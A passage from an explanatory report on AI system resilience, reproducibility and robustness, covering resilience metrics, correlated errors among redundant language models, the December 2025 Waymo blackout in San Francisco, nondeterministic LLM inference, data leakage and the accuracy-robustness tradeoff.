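If the server that runs the X-ray software overheats, a system that *resists* the disruption continues at full speed, perhaps because it has spare cooling. A system that *degrades gracefully* might score only the images of emergency patients. It *recovers* when full service returns, and it *adapts* if staff then change something so that the next hot day causes less disruption. This report classes resisting without any loss as robustness, but most official definitions of resilience include it.

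The first edition of ISO/IEC 9837, *Systems and software engineering* (2026), covers engineered systems of every kind. Its introduction describes resilience as the capability to "avoid, withstand, and recover from adversity". Including avoidance is unusual, and it means that a hospital makes its system more resilient by moving its server to a cooler room before a heatwave, even if the server would have failed in the old room.

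In its 2024 draft of the standard, ISO/IEC noted that a system can be required to do different things under adversity than in normal operation. For example, a hospital could require the system to flag X-rays for all patients on an ordinary day, but only for emergency patients during an outage. The hospital has to set the lower requirement in advance, because otherwise the supplier can claim that whatever still works is enough.

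The online glossary of NIST collects definitions of resilience from the institute's own publications and other US government documents, and these differ too.

| Definition | Resisting | Degrading gracefully | Recovering | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 9837, introduction | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 9837, 2024 draft, with notes | Yes | Allows a different requirement under adversity | Yes | Yes |
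| NIST, from a systems engineering handbook | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST, for information systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| NIST, from a US presidential directive | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, for contingency planning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

Software that shuts down in every power cut but restarts within a minute could satisfy the contingency planning definition of resilience, but it would fail the engineering handbook's definition, which requires a system to maintain its capability throughout.

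### Depth, duration and the safe minimum

In a 2003 study of communities hit by earthquakes, Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed measuring resilience by adding up the performance lost over time:

L = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

Q(t) is performance at time t as a percentage of the normal level, t₀ is the start of the disruption, and t₁ is the moment of full recovery. On a graph, L is the area between the normal level and actual performance. For the X-ray service, Q might be the number of urgent cases that reach a radiologist within an hour, as a percentage of the usual number.

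Suppose one system loses 55 points for 2 hours and another loses 15 points for 24 hours. The first loses 110 point-hours and the second 360, so the first does better on this measure. But if the hospital considers anything below 60% unsafe, only the first becomes unsafe.

| | Short, deep loss | Long, shallow loss |
|---|---|---|
| Performance lost | 55 points for 2 hours | 15 points for 24 hours |
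| Area measure | 110 point-hours | 360 point-hours |
| Lowest level | 45% | 85% |
| Time below a safe minimum of 60% | 2 hours | None |
| Share of the day at or above the minimum | 92% | 100% |

*System Resilience*, a reference article for systems engineers by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, lists several alternatives. One divides performance by the minimum needed and integrates the ratio over time. This doesn't solve the problem, because good hours offset bad ones. Over the whole day, the system with the deep loss averages 1.59 times the minimum and the other averages 1.42 times. If an engineer must choose a single metric, the article suggests the expected availability of the required capability, which is the chance that the system will deliver the required level, weighted by the probability of each kind of disruption. The last row of the table shows this for one disruption. The hospital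 would still need to know the depth of the loss, because this metric counts a service at 59% and one at zero as equally unavailable.

Duration has two parts, the time to detect a problem and the time to restore the service. If staff took 90 minutes to notice the deep loss and 30 minutes to repair it, halving the detection time would save 41 point-hours, while halving the repair time would save only 14. A supplier that promised to restore service within 30 minutes of a call would have kept its promise even though the outage lasted two hours. A contract should therefore measure restoration time from when performance falls, although someone may have to work out that moment afterwards from the system's logs.

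### How systems limit a loss and recover

Suppose the X-ray supplier installs an update on a Monday, and the software now misses half of the suspicious images. Nothing crashes, so someone has to discover the fault.

*Anomaly detection* means looking for departures from normal in a system or its environment. The hospital might count how many X-rays the software flags each day. If the software usually flags 20 out of 200, the faulty update cuts this to about 10. Because the count also varies by chance, an alarm set to go off at 7 flags or fewer would catch the fault on only about one day in five. An alarm set at 11 would catch it on about seven days in ten, but would also raise a false alarm roughly every two months. Neither setting would help if the faulty software flagged ten healthy patients in place of the ten ill ones it missed. Radiologists would have to check a sample of the images themselves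 to notice that.

An alarm, a missing answer or a low-confidence answer can trigger a switch to *a simpler rule or a person*. The simpler rule might show emergency patients first and everyone else in order of arrival. It can't go wrong in the same way as the model, but it gives up most of the model's benefit. A person can do better but may receive too much work at once. Radiologists who can sort 30 images an hour easily keep up with their usual 20. If a fault sends them 60 an hour, the backlog grows by 30 an hour, and after two hours a new image waits two hours. The switch may also never happen if it depends on low confidence and the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

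If neither the model nor the fallback can perform acceptably, the system should *stop safely*. Whether a stop is safe depends on what surrounds the system. X-ray software that stops without a clear notice is dangerous because a radiologist may assume the software has cleared an unflagged image. A stopped system may also need power or attention to stay safe. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that driverless taxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

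*Redundancy* means having more than one way to do the same job. A second server might take over when the first stops responding, or a second model might check each answer and call in a radiologist when the two models disagree. Brtis and colleagues distinguish identical copies from different means of doing the job. An identical copy protects the hospital against a broken server but not against Monday's update, which the supplier has installed on both servers. The changeover can also fail, for example if the program that should trigger it runs on the broken server.

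Once engineers suspect the update, they can *return to an earlier version* by reinstalling the software from the previous Friday. This fails if nobody kept that version with its settings, if the hospital's other software has since changed the format of its data, or if the update was not the cause. Even when it restores the service, it doesn't undo the harm, so somebody still has to find and recheck the images that the software read after the update.

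### Why redundant models fail together

Shared errors weaken a majority vote, just as they weaken a simple backup. If three models each misread 10% of X-rays, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of images when their errors are independent and on 10% when all three misread the same images.

N-version programming is voting among separately written programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment with 27 versions, which Butler and Finelli cited against relying on redundancy in aviation. The versions came from two universities and were individually extremely reliable, according to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). Knight and Leveson still rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently, at the 99% confidence level. In a passage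 quoted by the engineer Ganssle, they limit that conclusion to the particular problem they set.

Engineers were long discouraged by the cost of writing several versions of a program, but language models have made it cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how people have started experimenting with the method again. Assuming that the versions fail independently is no safer with language models than with human programmers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so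 better models may not make better backups.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested how correlated errors affect a majority vote. The best of its 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. If each model had been right 80% of the time and erred independently, the vote would have been correct on 99.6%. Correlation doesn't explain the whole gap, because weak models also lower the accuracy of a vote in which all models count equally. More direct evidence of correlation is that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The paper's conclusion that the group collectively "knows" the answer is therefore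 generous.

Correlated errors also make averaging less useful. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and have no common bias, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by about 32% at a correlation of 0.2 and about 8% at 0.77.

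Researchers measure joint failure in different ways, and a buyer can easily confuse the results. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, six of them in common, and give the same wrong answer to five of those six. They agree on 83% of the questions that both get wrong. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by all the questions that at least one model gets wrong, which gives 5 out of 14, or 36%. A hospital choosing a backup needs a simpler number, the share of the main model's missed tumours that the backup catches. It can measure this only on cases that the main model has missed, and a good model misses few.

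### The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

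By Waymo's count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the cars had no notable difficulty with the signals for the first few hours, but that requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. The timeline combines the two filings.

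| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote workers surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
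| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistakenly count these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. According to Waymo, the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

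Waymo said the fallback became overloaded when a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed its replies. Its hotline for emergency services failed in a similar way. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, and dispatchers were on hold for most of that time, including most of one 53-minute call. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

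On an ordinary day, one car's uncertainty is mostly unrelated to another's, so a small remote team can serve a large fleet. In the blackout, hundreds of cars with the same software met the same problem within hours, much as redundant models fail on the same question. The jam then made each stopped car harder to deal with. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so they might have to be moved in a particular order to clear the street. Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the cars already on the road. The city also had less capacity to help because emergency calls were about 40% above the daily average.

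The size of the loss is harder to determine. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43, but this doesn't show how many were on duty that evening. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate the area measure for the cars' effect on the streets. The city found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effect of stranded cars can be difficult to separate from that of the outage. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents.

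Waymo has since made two changes that address the causes it identified. An automatic alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which should help Waymo detect problems sooner. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the remote workers' load but removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced for safety. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often those checks had prevented mistakes.

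The hotline had shown this weakness before. SFMTA says that during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response, until the mayor texted the company. He had to text it again in December, when a car was blocking a fire engine (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026). A state law gives operators of driverless cars until July 2026 to start connecting emergency crews with a person within 30 seconds.

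State officials asked Waymo for its procedures for major disruptions before they approved an expansion of its service in August 2026, but the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) confirms only that the company's passenger safety plan meets the commission's rules. Another agency is responsible for the safety of the cars on public roads. San Francisco wants the state to also require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in joint exercises. Koopman would demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants backup for the remote operations themselves, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An earthquake could be a harder test than the blackout, because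 the cars' requests might not reach anyone if it also cut communications.

Waymo had more warning of the heavy rain that flooded streets in the city on 18 November 2026. It tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another broke down elsewhere. Taking cars off the road early is avoidance in the sense of ISO/IEC 9837, and it works only for disruptions the company can foresee.

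## How reproducibility is defined and measured

Engineers and scientists both need reproducibility. Engineers who investigate a failure usually try to make it happen again. If the X-ray software cleared an image with an obvious tumour, they load the same image and check whether the software clears it again. If it doesn't, they have little to work on and can't easily tell whether a later repair has fixed anything. Scientists repeat experiments because a result that nobody else can obtain may be a mistake.

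### Three questions behind one word

People use the word to ask three different questions about AI:

- Does the same system give the same output again?
- Does the same training procedure produce an equivalent model?
- Can another team confirm a published finding?

A system can be reproducible in one sense but not in another. X-ray software may give an image exactly the same score every time, even though its supplier has lost the training settings and couldn't build an equally good model. Another hospital may confirm that a different program helps radiologists, even if that program's scores for the same image vary slightly from run to run.

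The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results somebody has checked. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines three terms. *Repeatability* means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. *Reproducibility* means that an independent group can obtain the same result with the original authors' code and data. *Replicability* means that an independent group can obtain the same result with materials it developed itself.

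In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match usage in other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. It left earlier badges as they were, so a "Results Replicated" badge from April 2020 means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge from June 2020. Specialists still get confused. For example, *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) calls ACM's current definition of reproducibility inconsistent with its own, although both describe an independent researcher who works with the original authors' materials.

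Measurement scientists treat reproducibility as a matter of degree. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of ISO 5725, deals with how widely results scatter when people measure the same thing more than once. Under *repeatability conditions*, the same operator uses the same method and equipment in the same place within a short time. Under *reproducibility conditions*, different operators use the same method on identical items in different places with different equipment. Scatter is smallest under repeatability conditions and largest under reproducibility conditions. The standard covers only results on a continuous scale, so it suits test scores better than text. It also counts scatter as part of accuracy, so a method whose results are right on average but widely scattered is inaccurate in ISO's sense.

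Reproducibility also depends on what has to be the same. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) separates the *outcome* of an experiment from the *analysis* and the *interpretation*. In a test of the X-ray software, the outcome is the flag on each image, the analysis is the sensitivity that testers calculate from the flags, and the interpretation is the conclusion that, say, the software finds more tumours than an older product. A second team might get different flags on a few images and a sensitivity one percentage point lower, and still reach the same conclusion. Gundersen's definition requires only that independent investigators draw the same conclusions by following the original team's documentation.

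| Question | ACM's term | Nearest conditions in ISO 5725 | What usually has to match, in Gundersen's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output from the same system? | Repeatability | Repeatability | Outcome |
| Equivalent model from the same training procedure? | Repeatability for the original team, reproducibility for another team | Between the two | Analysis |
| Published finding confirmed by another team? | Reproducibility with the original materials, replicability with new ones | Reproducibility, if the method stays the same | Interpretation |

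The ACM and ISO terms fit retraining least well, because ACM and ISO wrote them for computations and measurements in general. Gundersen uses a separate word, *corroboration*, for new evidence in favour of a theory. If a different experiment also suggests that the X-ray software is useful, it corroborates the claim but doesn't reproduce the first experiment.

### Why a language model varies with random sampling switched off

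A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Users can switch off this random sampling by setting the *temperature* to zero, so that the software always picks the token with the highest score. The same question should then always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

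The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again leave 1,000. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, as an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows:

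(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a number too large to leave room for that digit. Horace He, who wrote the article for the AI company in September 2025, also added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although their exact sum is zero.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each score, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*. In a large batch, each of the chip's processing units can compute a whole sum alone, adding a, b, c and d in turn. In a small batch, some units would be idle, so the software may give a + b to one unit and c + d to another, then combine the two partial sums. The two methods can give results that differ in the last digits, and users can't control which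 one the server uses.

The difference is usually tiny, and it changes the output only if two tokens have almost the same score. But each token influences the tokens after it, so one changed token can lead to a different answer.

Many engineers had a simpler explanation, that the sums vary because a chip's processing units finish in an unpredictable order. He tested this by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the result never changed. He says the calculations a language model needs to produce text normally contain no step that depends on which unit finishes first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists such steps as another source of variation, because some software libraries use them for speed. The two accounts are compatible, but an engineer would have to check which libraries a particular server uses to know whether these steps could affect its results.

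### The Thinking Machines experiment and its successors

He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model. He set the temperature to zero, gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching word for word.

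All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so a test of factual accuracy would not have detected the difference.

The remedy, called *batch invariance*, is to make the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. It slows the software, which can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up the work. On a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Developers of widely used server software have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes its adoption in SGLang.

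The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that batch-invariant software cut the text produced per second by up to 74%. The slowdown can also affect people who didn't ask for repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a whole batch slowed by 56% when a single request in it required a repeatable answer, and suggests that this may be why the use of repeatable answers is largely confined to debugging and verification.

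Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method. They found that most standard routines already add numbers in the same order when the batch size is fixed. Their system therefore processes each user's prompt separately, then uses dummy entries to fill every batch to a fixed size while the model generates its answers. It produced between 15% and 324% more text per second than batch-invariant software. But the dummy entries waste computation when the server has few users. In a test with only one active request, the system was slower than batch-invariant software once the fixed size exceeded 64. It is better suited to running large test sets than to a chatbot with few users.

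In a short test of this system, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then together, and generated at most eight tokens per prompt. Eight matching tokens are weak evidence by themselves, because even without any fix, He's texts agreed for their first 102 tokens. The probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, which is stronger evidence because a rounding difference would probably change a probability before it changed the chosen token.

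Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only if the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and way the model is split across chips all stay the same. A hospital that moves its system to newer chips may get different answers from the same model, even with the fix in place.

People who compare models need to know how much all this changes a score. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of commercial models in which the gap between the best and worst outcomes available across repeated runs reached 70%. Those are extremes, and two runs would normally differ much less. Bogavelli and colleagues' figure of roughly six changed answers in 100 for identical office prompts gives a better idea of everyday variation.

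*Stochastic CHAOS* opposes efforts to make output reproducible and regards variation as essential to language models. A fixed answer can hide how close the model was to giving a different one. A tester who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice learns more from 100 varied answers than from one answer repeated 100 times. But the tester can get varied answers by turning on random sampling and recording the *seed*, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. If the software also fixes the order in which numbers are added, the tester can then repeat any answer exactly. The tester cannot do this when the variation depends on other customers' traffic.

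### Training an equivalent model

Training usually starts from random parameters and presents the examples in random order, so the same code and data can produce a different model each time. Developers can fix the random seed, but rounding differences may remain, and thousands of training steps can enlarge them. Albertoni and colleagues mention graphics chips and additional software libraries as sources of randomness.

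It is therefore often unrealistic to demand an identical model, so developers need to specify how much difference they will accept. Suppose a supplier trains its X-ray model five times with different seeds, and the sensitivities are 88%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 92%. The average is 90% and the standard deviation, a measure of typical scatter, is about 1.6 points. If the supplier publishes only the 92%, another team that follows the same procedure will probably get a lower figure, even without making a mistake. Two models with the same sensitivity may still miss different tumours.

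Rounding can also determine whether training works. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and is then adjusted so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Separate programs often handle the writing and the adjustment, and they compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on maths problems without correcting for this mismatch, performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with a standard statistical correction, and also when both programs produced identical numbers. The lab's article describes only one run of each kind, so it doesn't show how often training collapses.

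More often, a second team cannot reproduce a result because it lacks information. *Reproducibility*, a handbook entry by Albertoni and colleagues, lists the usual obstacles: missing training data, missing or faulty code, incomplete descriptions of the model or the training procedure, vaguely defined metrics, and selective reporting of results. It also describes a bronze, silver and gold scale for research in the life sciences. Authors earn bronze by publishing their data, model and code. For silver, they also make the necessary software installable with a single command, record the key details of the analysis and remove sources of randomness. For gold, a single command must rerun the entire analysis.

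Even the gold standard for reproducibility is of limited use if the training run is too expensive to repeat. A university can retrain an X-ray classifier, but hardly anyone outside the largest companies could retrain a leading language model. Outsiders can test the finished language model and check claims about it, but they have to rely on the developer's account of how it was made.

### Differences between laboratories

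When several teams run the same test, some of the scatter arises within each team and some between teams. If the two are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R is the total standard deviation of a single result from a randomly chosen laboratory.

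The Standardized Biofilm Methods Laboratory's *Assessing Resemblance, Repeatability, and Reproducibility for quantitative methods* (2012) applies the formula to a study in which eight laboratories each tested a disinfectant three times. The variance was 0.0293 within laboratories and 0.0894 between them, so about 75% of the total came from differences between laboratories. Repeating the test many times in one laboratory would have revealed only the within-laboratory variance.

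In AI testing, a "laboratory" is a team with its own prompts, software, hardware and way of marking answers. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points when one team repeats the test, and differences between teams have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The total standard deviation is √(0.6² + 1.5²) = √2.61, or about 1.6 points.

A single reported gain of 1 point is therefore weak evidence that a model is better. If two teams each test one of two equally good models and the scatter is normally distributed, their scores will differ by at least 1 point about two-thirds of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the gap would have to exceed about 4.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

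Averaging ten runs by the same team reduces the total standard deviation only from 1.6 to 1.5 points, because the difference between teams remains. Averaging one run from each of ten teams reduces it to about 0.5.

It also helps if one team tests both models, since its habits may then affect both scores equally. Only the 0.6 points would then matter, and two equally good models would differ by 1 point or more about one time in four. But a team's prompts may suit one model better than the other. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change to the questions often altered the ranking of models, so a single team's comparison can be repeatable and still depend on that team's wording.

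The formula applies to repeated measurements of the same thing, so it doesn't cover the spread in the first Epic sepsis model's results, which came from health systems with different patients. That variation concerns how well the model carries over to new conditions, and a hospital can't remove it by standardising the test.

### Data leakage

A second team can rerun the original code and get exactly the published figure even though the figure is wrong, because the code may contain an error that inflates the result every time. One common error is *data leakage*, in which a model has access to information during development or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, if a developer puts one X-ray of a patient in the training data and another in the test data, the model may recognise the patient's ribs instead of the disease.

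In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of such errors affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Some papers did not properly separate training data from test data. Others gave the model an input that stood in for the answer, as doctors' orders may have done in the first Epic sepsis model. Others tested the model on cases unlike those it was meant for.

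Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. After they corrected the studies' errors, the advantage disappeared.

The count of 294 comes from earlier reviews that had found leakage, so it isn't an error rate and doesn't cover fields that nobody had reviewed. A later version of their list covered 30 fields and 648 papers, but part of that growth may reflect more people looking. In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers published REFORMS, a checklist in which authors explain how they prevented leakage. Such a checklist can help careful authors find their own mistakes, but it doesn't replace a test on new data.

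ACM's distinction matters for leakage because reproducing a study with its original materials would repeat the error, whereas replicating the study with newly collected data would probably reveal it. Leakage is harder to check for in language models, because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training data contained. NIST's programme of secret test data is one attempt to get around this.

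### Commercial models that change or disappear

When researchers test a model through a company's online service, the company controls whether anyone can repeat the test. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that many published studies had used. After researchers complained, it kept access open for them. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can run new experiments to check whether a high score came from leaked test questions or an unusual prompt, although the published results may still be correct.

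When a company updates a model without changing its name, two teams may believe they tested the same model and blame each other's methods for a difference the update caused. Many companies therefore offer dated versions alongside a general name that always points to the latest one. Researchers who record only the general name can't tell later which version they tested.

Comparing dated versions of a model can also correct a false alarm. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. All the numbers in their test were prime. Kapoor and Narayanan tried numbers that weren't prime, and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The model's usual answer had changed, but neither version could tell primes from other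 numbers. Kapoor and Narayanan could discover this only because OpenAI still offered both versions.

A company that depends on such a model can watch for unannounced updates by running a fixed set of questions every week. It first needs to measure how much the answers vary on an ordinary day and then look for larger shifts in its scores, since wording can change without an update, as it did in the texts about Feynman.

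Open-weight models avoid part of the problem. Anyone with the necessary hardware can download the Qwen model that He used and repeat his experiment, even if the model's developer stops supporting it. The generated text may still differ on other chips.

### Records for replaying a failure

Suppose an airline's AI agent refunds a customer €900 instead of €90. To find out why, engineers need the conversation, the agent's instructions, the booking database and the software that ran the model, because the agent's decision depended on all of these.

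| Record | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, or a copy of its weights | To be sure they are testing the model that failed |
| Complete input, including the company's standing instructions and any attached documents | To give the model the same text |
| Replies from databases, searches and other tools | To recreate a situation that may have changed since |
| Sampling settings and seed | To repeat the random choices |
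| Software versions, hardware and division of the model among chips | To repeat the rounding |
| Size and arrangement of each batch, unless the software makes them irrelevant | To repeat the order of addition |
| Every intermediate step, the final output and the times | To check whether the replay matches the original |

During the replay, the engineers should feed the agent the recorded database replies, because the booking may no longer exist in the live database. If the agent again decides on €900, they can change one item at a time, such as a sentence in the instructions, and see whether the error disappears. They can also start from the last correct step, which saves time if the agent took 40 steps before the mistake.

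The airline can keep most of these records, but the company that runs the model usually controls the weights, the hardware and the batches. If that company withdraws the model, the airline can still use its records to show what the agent received and did, which may matter in court, but it can't test whether a different instruction would have prevented the error. The records also contain customers' personal data, so the airline has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

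If engineers can't replay a failure exactly, they can run the same case many times and count how often the failure occurs. As in reliability testing, they need about 300 runs without a failure to rule out a 1% chance of failure per run, so five clean runs are not enough reason to stop investigating.

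## How one property can hold while another fails, and what this means for safety

A good score for one property is weak evidence for the others. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary image classifier that labelled 93.8% of its test photographs correctly. When they altered the photographs slightly to mislead it, it labelled none of them correctly. The gap between other pairs of properties can be just as large.

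| What holds | What fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Accuracy | Data leakage made complex models look better at predicting civil wars, and rerunning the same code would repeat the error |
| Accuracy | Robustness | Yang and colleagues' classifier fell from 93.8% to 0% under attack |
| Robustness | Resilience | Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in San Francisco, but stranded cars still blocked streets after the company suspended its service |
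| Reliability within narrow conditions | Robustness | Two copies of an eye-screening model were calibrated alike on four familiar types of camera but not on a fifth |
| Consistency | Accuracy | GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours |
| Reliability | Safety | Control software at a chemical plant did exactly what its specification required, and the reactor overheated |

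The properties are still related. Taori and colleagues found that image classifiers that were more accurate on familiar photographs usually did better on new ones too. The relationship is disputed for deliberate attacks, where better robustness often comes with lower accuracy.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Developers often defend a classifier with *adversarial training*, in which they generate altered images that fool the model and train it to label them correctly. This can make the model less accurate on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that this loss may be unavoidable, and proves that it is for one invented task.

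In this task, a model predicts whether a label y is +1 or −1 from one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak clue points the right way only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points the right way 99.9% of the time. A model that uses this average is more accurate than one that relies on the strong clue, which is right 95% of the time.

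Suppose an attacker can change every clue by up to 2η, or 0.06. When y is +1, the attacker can shift the mean of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong clue is barely affected, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

A cleverer model can't escape the problem by combining the clues. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a model's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

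p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19 × 0.01, or 19%. Out of 10,000 cases, the strong clue is wrong in 500. A model with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it must follow the weak clues in at least 400 of those 500 cases. The attacker then reverses the weak clues in the other 9,500 cases. The model can't distinguish these from cases in which the strong clue is wrong, so it follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time and gets the answer wrong. It is right in at most 1,900 of the 9,500 cases, and the remaining 500 can't raise the total above 1,900.

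A model that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without an attack. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers accuracy under attack by at least 76 points, from 95% to at most 19%. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

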